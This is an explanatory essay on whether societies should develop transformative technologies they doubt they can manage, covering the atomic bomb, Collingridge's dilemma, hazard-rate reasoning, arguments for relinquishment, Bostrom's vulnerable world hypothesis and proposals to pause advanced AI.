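# Whether society should pursue transformative technologies when it doubts its capacity to manage them

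## The question and the gap behind it

Some technologies change human life so much that the people developing them doubt whether anyone will manage the result well. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, and genetic engineering and artificial intelligence raise the same doubt. Philosophers, economists and students of technology have long disagreed about what a society with such doubts should do. In this dispute, a *transformative technology* is one that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution or put civilisation itself at risk.

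On 25 April 1945 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, briefed Harry Truman on the atomic bomb. Truman had been president for thirteen days and knew almost nothing about the project. *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) reproduces the memorandum for that meeting. Stimson began by predicting that the United States would probably have the weapon within four months and that no other country could catch up for some years. He was practically certain that the lead would not last, because scientists in many countries knew parts of the process and cheaper methods would come. One day, he thought, a small nation or even a group might build a bomb in secret. He also warned that no system of control considered so far would be adequate, and that moral progress had fallen so far behind technical progress that the bomb might one day destroy modern civilisation.

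Stimson did not propose stopping. The work had begun out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany was by then about two weeks from surrender, yet Stimson recalled that in four years he had never heard a responsible member of the government suggest that the country should not use atomic energy in war. He also wrote that if people could solve the problem of the weapon's proper use, they might secure the peace of the world. In March he had told Roosevelt that, before using the bomb, the government must decide whether to control it after the war by secrecy or by international agreement. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, and governments were still arguing about international control a year later.

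Stimson's predicament has a general form. A society has a transformative technology within reach and some choice about whether and when to develop it, but it has decent grounds for doubting that it can manage what follows. Should it give the technology up, wait, go ahead, or develop it more slowly or in a different order? The question is hard only if the technology also promises a great deal and the society is unsure whether it would destroy itself by developing it.

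### Three abilities that can come apart

The *capacity to manage* a technology consists of three abilities. Foresight is knowing what the technology will do. Control is being able to steer or reverse it. Judgment is knowing what to use it for. A society can have one of these and lack another, though people often refer to all three with a single word like "readiness" or "wisdom".

In 1945 Stimson had a good deal of foresight but little control, since he predicted that the bomb would spread and had no means of preventing it. The early car was the reverse. Croy (1996) retells the example in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 changing the design or use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, leaded petrol or what cars would do to social life. Civil aviation falls between the two, because good control makes up for some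 missing foresight. Engineers cannot calculate every way in which so complex a system might fail, but, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, they can build in several layers of safety so that one failure does not lead to the next.

Judgment is harder to isolate, but the bomb again offers a case. In June 1945 a panel of four leading physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised Stimson's committee on whether to use the weapon against Japan. Some of their colleagues wanted a harmless demonstration first. The panel favored military use, but added that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power would bring. The panel's members understood the bomb's physical effects about as well as anyone alive, and their government controlled every existing bomb, but more knowledge of physics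 would not have settled how the weapon should be used.

So anyone who wants to delay a technology should explain which ability the delay would improve. Research can improve foresight, and laws and treaties can strengthen control. It is much less clear whether time alone improves judgment.

### What is supposed to be lagging

The idea that technology changes faster than society adapts to it is at least a century old. The American sociologist William Ogburn called this *cultural lag* in *Social Change* (1922). He divided culture into material things, such as machines and buildings, and the customs, laws and institutions that adapt to them. The material part usually changes first, causing a period of maladjustment until the rest catches up. One of his examples was industrial injury. American factories were maiming workers in large numbers by the 1870s, but most states did not pass compensation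 laws until the 1910s, and workers hurt in the meantime bore the losses themselves. In Ogburn's account, law and custom do eventually catch up.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote extensively about nuclear weapons, identified a different shortfall. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in one flight, but nobody can picture or mourn that many deaths. An engineer may calculate a weapon's yield exactly and still have no adequate idea of what it would do. Laws cannot repair this failure of imagination and feeling.

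In his essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Henry Kissinger, the former American Secretary of State, contrasts artificial intelligence with the printing press. He argues that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread, whereas AI has arrived before anyone has worked out a philosophy to guide it. In terms of the three abilities, he is describing a lack of judgment.

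The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the broadest version in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". By wisdom he means maturity, coordination and foresight together. His opening evidence is a near miss from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962 the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59, out of radio contact and under attack from small depth charges, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59 and refused. The episode is good evidence of weak control over a particular weapon, but it gives less support to a claim about the wisdom of a whole species, which nobody has a way to measure.

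In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord says that the benefits of technology, taken as a whole, have far exceeded the everyday risks that came with it. He worries instead about rare and very large disasters. People normally learn to manage things by trial and error, but they cannot learn this way from an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, because there is no second try.

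Someone can accept all this and still keep building. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield the power that AI is about to give them. He also calls the transition inevitable, and thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. So the gap alone does not settle what to do. Waiting helps if Ogburn is right about what lags, because legislators do eventually pass laws, but if Anders is right, a society could wait for decades and be no readier.

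### Collingridge's dilemma

None of these writers explains why a society that notices a problem does not fix it in time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered an explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must foresee them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that this is rarely possible, and called the problem the *dilemma of control*.

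Early in its life, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify requiring changes, as with the car in 1908. By the time the harms are clear, as they are with the car today, the technology is hard to change because other technologies built around it would have to change too, and because firms and users have a stake in keeping it as it is.

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to rely on better forecasting. He advised people to expect mistakes and to favour *corrigible* decisions, meaning those where people can discover an error and undo the damage quickly and at little cost. This favours many small units over a few huge ones, short building times, low fixed costs, and keeping several competing technologies available. One of his cautionary examples was electricity supply. Planners forecast growing demand and build large power stations as a precaution. Consumers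 adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast appears to have been right. Meanwhile, changing course becomes more expensive.

Collingridge's dilemma is much better known than his remedy. Writers on *responsible innovation*, a movement that wants researchers and funders to think ahead about the effects of their work, often cite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), found that the more detailed accounts discuss corrigibility, but that the literature neglects most of his related advice: keeping options open, keeping the cost of control low, moving in small steps, and distrusting experts whose work serves the large organisations that commission it. The literature also tends to omit his most demanding advice, to avoid decisions that cannot be taken incrementally.

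Croy fairly objects that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to buy takes the foresight that Collingridge says nobody has. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have priced the monitoring of it either. Croy would settle for keeping some corrigible options among those under development. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge flexibility from the technology itself, without knowing what will go wrong, and this seems right up to a point. A nuclear power station takes years to build and a rooftop solar panel takes a day or two, whatever problems either turns out to have. But a buyer who knows which option is more flexible still doesn't know whether the flexibility is worth its price.

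*Social Control of Technological Risks* holds that experience has refuted the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which control always comes too late. For example, regulators may already understand the pollutants a new factory process emits, even if the process itself is unfamiliar. The article finds that technologies are hardest to manage when the mechanism of harm is new, when the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. Transformative technologies tend to have all three features.

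Collingridge's remedy is also limited for these technologies, because people can correct a mistake only if they survive it. Where one error could be final, his advice to avoid irreversible steps becomes a reason not to take the step at all, or to find a way to break it into smaller ones.

### Danger that depends on time

Whether to wait also depends on how danger builds up over time. The *hazard rate*, a term from statistics, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through twelve months is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886, so the risk over the year is about 11 percent. It is a little under 12 percent because each month's danger only counts if no catastrophe happened in the earlier months. Over ten years, the same monthly rate gives a risk of about 70 percent, and if the rate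 never falls, catastrophe is certain eventually.

If the rate instead starts at 1 percent and halves every month, the total risk over all future time is just under 2 percent. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build their analysis in *Existential Risk and Growth* on this contrast. A society has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough.

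EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* separates two kinds of danger, a distinction it traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* builds up for as long as society stays in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example. If nobody can deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029. A *transition risk* comes from the step to a new condition and doesn't depend on how long society then stays there. The usual example is the arrival of very capable AI. If switching on a new kind of system carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, waiting a year leaves the chance at 5 percent unless somebody uses the year to make the system safer.

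State risks are a reason to hurry towards any technology that would end them. Transition risks do not in general favour speed or delay, because the value of extra time depends on what people do with it. State risks can be human-made as well as natural. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes nuclear war as a human-made state risk and, following Ord, puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century. One technology can also carry both kinds of risk. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the project had to satisfy themselves that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, which was a transition risk because it concerned a single step. Nuclear arsenals have posed a state risk ever since.

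### Four answers

A society that doubts its capacity to manage a technology can decide not to develop it, with no plan to resume, which is known as *relinquishment*. It can wait until it has reached some stated level of wisdom, safety knowledge or agreement, a view called *maturity first* in this report. Or it can go ahead, on the grounds that people learn to manage a technology mostly by using it.

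Society can also keep developing technologies but change the speed or the order. *Pacing* means limiting how fast a technology's capabilities grow. *Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Pacing has recently found support among people who build AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world may have to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, by the count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They wrote that the world currently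 lacks these tools, and they did not call for a slowdown now.

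## The case for giving up dangerous technologies

One of the earliest arguments for relinquishment appears in a satirical novel. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country whose people destroyed most of their machines some five hundred years earlier, after reading a scholar's treatise against them. The scholar feared that machines were improving far faster than people were. He wanted to destroy the most advanced ones while people still could, even though the machines then in use were harmless. He admitted that a sudden end to steam power would cause anarchy, but thought that if machines kept improving, people would sink comfortably to the rank of their own horses and dogs.

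In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, the Erewhonians fought a civil war over whether to give up their machines, which reportedly halved the population. The winners burned the engineers' workshops and treatises. After arguing at length over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle, they agreed to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and did so.

It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this, but Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was serious when he wrote *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He was worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) because their products might copy themselves. A single engineered organism or tiny robot could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy also thought that individuals could misuse these technologies with knowledge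 alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected defensive shields and the colonisation of space as solutions, and concluded that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Butler's scholar and Joy make much the same argument: some technologies will destroy civilisation unless somebody prevents it, society cannot reliably prevent it, and nobody can undo an invention. They conclude that society should not make these technologies.

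The conclusion doesn't quite follow unless the argument also includes a reason to think that a chance of catastrophe outweighs whatever good the technology might do, and a way to recognise dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. Joy's own record of recognising them is mixed. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", devices that would build almost anything molecule by molecule, was likely within twenty years, but twenty-six years later nobody has built one.

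### Jonas and the priority of the bad forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas tried to supply the moral reason for giving up dangerous technologies in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that all previous ethics had assumed that the human condition was fixed and that human action had a short reach. Modern technology, he thought, had made both assumptions false. Jonas therefore proposed a new duty to act so that the effects of one's action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He included the word "genuine" because he wanted to protect what makes people human as well as their survival. Berdinesen (2023), in an essay also called *The Imperative of Responsibility*, connects this concern with Martin Heidegger's complaint that technology leads people to see everything,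 including themselves, as raw material.

Jonas added a rule for decisions under uncertainty. If a technology might end humanity or destroy its essence, people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. He argued that a person may gamble with his own money but not with the existence of everyone, including people not yet born. Jonas allowed that a leader might risk everything to save a people from destruction. He thought this exception did not cover most new technology, because its purpose is to improve life, and people can live without the improvement.

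He also thought that people *ought* to fear for future generations. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) interprets this as a stronger claim than that such fear would be fitting or useful. He also defended people who sound alarms. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he wrote that they prophesy doom to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them later because things turned out well. This is fair to the alarmists, but it makes their warnings hard to check, since a false alarm and a successful warning can look the same afterwards.

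The duty rests on the claim that human beings ought to exist, which Jonas thought only metaphysics could justify, as Theis (2019) explains in *The Ethics of Responsibility*. A reader who rejects the metaphysics may still accept the duty out of ordinary concern for future generations.

A more practical problem with the rule on forecasts is that refusing a technology can also be catastrophic. Nick Bostrom describes a suitable case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Suppose the physicists who checked whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere had put the chance at 1 percent, and had needed ten more years to be sure. Testing the bomb would have risked everyone's life, while waiting would have risked leaving Hitler with the only bombs. A world under permanent Nazi rule would presumably not allow genuine human life in Jonas's sense, so his rule forbids both options. His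 exception for desperate leaders would permit the test, but it would also permit most arms races, because each side can claim to be saving its people from destruction.

The worst-case assumption about the rival may also be wrong. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggesting that Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler and that the prospect may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. So Jonas's rule is a clear guide only when refusing a technology carries no comparable danger.

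### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's article is the most careful attempt to define a technology that destroys civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

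Bostrom's main thought experiment starts in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, and calls this scenario "easy nukes". Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but he could not have persuaded them without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have guessed at the reason until some of them got it right. In the optimistic version, after the first few cities burned, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and shot people for possession. In the pessimistic version, factions fight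 civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Physics did not turn out that way, but nobody could have known that in 1933. The thought experiment therefore shows that a black ball is possible, but not how likely one is.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

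- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think that their security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

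Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. That death toll would be more than double the combined share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom set the threshold well short of existential catastrophe because he wanted to know what would justify drastic measures, and he thinks a disaster on this scale would. A follower of Jonas could not adopt the hypothesis unchanged, since humanity might lose 15 percent of its people and recover.

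### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom uses easily made nuclear weapons ("easy nukes") as an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology that puts mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still devastate civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause such destruction and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is over eight thousand people.

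In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), the danger comes from powerful states with fairly ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because submarines were hard to find, and this discouraged both from attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived more or less intact, so each would have had a reason to strike before the other did.

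The "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b) does not require anyone to intend harm. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. Each person adds only a tiny amount to the warming and gains a little by doing so. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of income might be enough to tempt half the world's population to act this way.

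The last type (Type-0) is an unforeseen accident. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would still go ahead, because they would have judged the benefits worth the risk. Physicists have analysed this scenario and found its chance negligible, but such analyses can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

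Relinquishment suits some of these cases better than others. It suits easy nukes and strangelets because the moment of invention may be the last chance to prevent disaster. Emissions accumulate slowly, so governments can see the problem and charge polluters afterwards without anyone having to give up the engine. With a safe first strike, the states that would have to refuse the technology have the strongest reasons to want it.

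Bostrom does not claim that his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. History does little to settle the question. He knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, although European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the peoples of the Americas. Scholars also disagree about how likely nuclear war was during the Cold War. In a 2013 estimate that Bostrom cites, Lundgren used a record of near misses to put the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50 percent, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low.

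### Defences that might arrive in time

Some defenders of Enlightenment values, by which they mean political liberty and technological progress, reply to Bostrom that even if black balls exist, society might find a defence before one does its damage. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, would limit the harm from an engineered disease without anyone spying on laboratories. They argue that if every dangerous invention has an antidote, society should develop new technologies quickly and have many people working on them.

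Their simplest model has two balls, one black and one white, where the white ball protects against the black. If nobody draws either, humanity lasts N centuries, until a natural disaster ends it. Each century counts as 1, so the total value is N. If people draw both balls in a random order, there is a one-half chance that the black one comes first and everyone dies, and a one-half chance that civilisation goes on indefinitely. The expected total therefore grows by one half per century and passes N after 2N centuries. If people draw both balls at the same moment, the danger disappears, so broad research on many fronts looks safer than one careful step at a time.

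However, the advantage of drawing several balls together shrinks quickly as the urn gets larger. Take a hundred balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and draw ten at a time. The chance that the two come out together is 9 in 99, so the chance that the black ball comes out first falls only from 50 percent to about 45 percent. The model also assumes that an antidote exists. Bostrom suspects there may be none for nuclear weapons. Joy doubted that shields against self-replicating technology would be any safer than the technology itself. He thought a swarm of tiny machines built to defend the biosphere might malfunction and attack it, much as an immune system can attack the body.

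### Inventions that nobody can undo

Joy pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and that people can copy them freely, which makes them hard to contain. Butler saw the same difficulty in his novel *Erewhon*. Long after the Erewhonians burned their technical books, antiquarians dug up the remaining machines and worked out what each had been for, though by then nobody wanted to use them.

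The idea behind a technology is hard to erase, but if building it depends on a large industry, the ability to do so can lapse when that industry closes, and restoring it may take years. This is true of nuclear weapons but would not be true of a simple recipe for a deadly virus. The claim that inventions are permanent is therefore most convincing for the technologies Joy feared most, which require only knowledge.

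But this is also a problem for relinquishment. If an idea is easy to use and impossible to forget, people elsewhere will probably find it too. If a thousand laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 63 percent. A society that gives up the research while others continue only postpones the invention and lets someone else make it.

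### Giving up some branches and keeping others

Bostrom calls relinquishment in its general form "exceedingly unpromising". He counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a complete halt would end nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He doubts that anyone could achieve this, and thinks that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Joy did not call for a complete halt, and expected that rice genetically engineered to contain more vitamin A would probably be a good thing. Bostrom does support refusing to develop particular technologies. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for easier access to bombs.

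Narrow refusals depend on knowing where the danger is. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that Bostrom gave up too early on finding it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (Ćirković), he says that repairing a car also looks "exceedingly unpromising" to an owner who knows nothing about its tens of thousands of parts. The owner takes it to a mechanic, who has a rough mental map of which parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a similar map for technology, modelled on the "tech trees" of video games, where each invention opens the way to others. They could then find the black balls while these are still in the urn, and leave them there. He answers those who call the task too complex by saying that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

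The analogy is less encouraging than he makes it sound. A mechanic's map is based on thousands of cars that have already broken down, and nobody has a comparable record of ruined civilisations. Ćirković suggests several methods, including one that researchers have used to rank technologies in the aerospace industry, but ranking known options is much easier than finding unknown ones. A good map would also be a list of ways to destroy civilisation, so its makers, like the imaginary Szilard, could not explain the danger without spreading it. A rough map might still be worth having if it covered only the few fields where the danger is already fairly clear.

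Knowing which research is dangerous would not let society avoid the danger and keep the benefit when the same research leads to both. Joy admitted that his three technologies do not divide cleanly into military and commercial uses, as he thought nuclear technology more or less had in 1945. Work on cheaper ways to make vaccines can also make it cheaper to grow pathogens. A badly aimed ban may even increase the share of users who intend harm. If governments prohibit laser enrichment, companies that wanted it for power stations will obey, but a state that wants bombs may not.

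Restricting access to a technology can sometimes avoid the problem. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order as a service, instead of every laboratory owning a machine to make it. Researchers would keep most of the benefit, and inspectors would have only a few places to watch.

### The watchers

Any serious ban needs inspectors. Joy thought enforcing his proposed ban would take a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy and freedom. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. In remarks reproduced in *Suggested Solutions*, a Stanford course project, Kurzweil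 said the only way to forgo technology in general would be a totalitarian system that used technology to deny it to everyone else. He was objecting to a general ban, but inspectors enforcing a narrow one would also have to look almost everywhere if the banned work needed only knowledge and common equipment.

Bostrom's own remedy faces the same difficulty. He expects little from giving up technologies or trying to change people's motives, so he turns to two powers that governments lack: preventive policing good enough to stop any individual from causing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to stop states from doing so. Both are needed because a state that polices its own citizens perfectly can still launch a first strike. With both in place, he argues, most research could safely continue even if some of it would lead to technologies that would otherwise devastate civilization.

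Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also argues that governments may have to build the system before they need it, because somebody might publish a laboratory result one week and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, leaving hours or days to respond. He admits that such a system, even on standby, would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

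Bostrom's critics think that a world government with total surveillance could be as bad as the dangers it is meant to prevent. The defenders of Enlightenment values point out that governments and conquerors have come closer than any inventor to his threshold for devastation. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population, and the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's. A world government with total surveillance would have strong reasons to crush dissent and suppress inventions that threatened its hold on power. It would also want dangerous technologies for itself, and Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would serve as well as a world government.

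Ćirković also worries that oppression creates people who want to destroy everything. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A character in a novel is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch.

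Ćirković would therefore shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarian movements. That may be worth doing for other reasons, but on Bostrom's figures it would not greatly reduce this particular risk. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one person willing to cause the destruction or a hundred thousand. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of such people would have only about a 6 percent chance of bringing it below the number required.

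Critics similarly accused Jonas, a philosopher of restraint, of eco-authoritarianism, a charge that Dinneen (2014) disputes in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*. Bostrom partly answers the worry about his own proposal. He suggests that designers could split control of a surveillance system among several independent bodies, so that none could run it alone, and that a system a government builds carefully in calm times might be less oppressive than one it builds in a panic. He leaves open whether the safeguards would hold for decades.

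Relinquishment and Bostrom's policing both depend on watching people. Inspectors enforcing a ban on development must watch those who could invent the technology, whereas police must watch everyone who could use it once it exists. The case for giving up a technology is strongest when inventing it takes a large laboratory and rare skills but using it would take only a kitchen and an afternoon, because the ban then requires far less surveillance. Joy gave essentially this reason for the American decision to abandon biological weapons, saying that they took an enormous effort to create but that others could easily copy them once they existed.

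## The case for waiting until society is ready

People who hold the *maturity first* view can share Joy's fears about a technology and still think it may be well worth having once society is ready. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work. Yet he told the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great if people eventually built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that they could steer properly.

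Someone who wants to wait has to explain what would count as being ready and how society would get there. They don't have to show that the technology will never be worth the danger, as someone who wants to give it up for good would.

### Safety first, then a long reflection

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed an extremely long wait. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People would first reach *existential security*, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. They would then spend a long period, which he and MacAskill call the *long reflection*, working out what kind of future they want. They would wait until after that to take steps that could permanently set the course of the future, such as genetically improving human biology.

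Existential security is demanding because, in practice, the risk of existential catastrophe has to keep falling. MichaelA's *What is existential security?* (2020) reproduces an example from Ord in which the risk starts at 1 percent per century and falls by a tenth each century, giving humanity a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. MichaelA adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were small enough. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion years. In either case, declaring that humanity has reached existential security means making a forecast about every century to come.

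MacAskill wants humanity to reflect afterwards because of its record of moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet he defended slavery on the grounds that some people could not live well without it. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold equally bad views without noticing. In 2018 interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he imagined ten billion people spending ten thousand years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable. If civilisation might last for billions of years, he said, this is like a young person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. In the meantime, people would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, higher intelligence and greater empathy.

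It is not entirely clear which technologies have to wait. Ord has since said that he meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill did too. But in 2018 MacAskill described a society with vastly more intelligence than ours, in which AI systems would supply philosophical arguments and people would judge them. His views have also changed. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as only one version of a "viatopia", an intermediate society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he opposed pausing AI capabilities now and preferred to slow down once AI is automating AI research. Yet he would have humanity wait until at least 2100 before settling other star systems, because the first to arrive might keep what they took.

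### Better people or cleverer ones

Ord and MacAskill hope that people will grow wiser given enough time. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu were less hopeful. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argued that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, where a person could help or hurt only a few neighbours. People therefore care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and their sympathy hardly grows as the number of victims rises. These habits suit life in small groups, but they leave people poorly equipped to deal with climate change, where millions of people each add a little to a distant harm, or with weapons that let a few people kill millions.

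Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity needs *moral enhancement*, an improvement in people's moral motives. They would rely on education as far as it works and add drugs or genetic changes if researchers find safe and effective ones. They set no date for resuming any particular technology, but they required that moral motivation catch up with technical power. They admitted that the biomedical research was at an early stage. Oxytocin, a hormone linked to trust, was an early candidate, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that it made people more cooperative towards their own group and readier to defend it against rivals, which is close to the bias Persson and Savulescu wanted to cure.

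In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call for a treaty to halt advanced AI worldwide, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend. AI companies hope that AI will help solve this problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's companion website, argues that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no way to check whether its solution was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore rather make some people more intelligent and give the problem to them, as they would presumably still have human motives.

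Persson and Savulescu worried about human motives. In a 2008 paper they argued that making people cleverer would speed up science, including the science of mass killing, and that this counts against cognitive enhancement unless extensive moral enhancement comes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they need to enhance only a small number of researchers, who would work on one problem under a treaty. That reply is reasonable as long as the enhancement stays with those researchers, which is hard to guarantee once clinics know how to do it.

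### A halt until experts and the public agree

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could still use current, safe AI. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks. The team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

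The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

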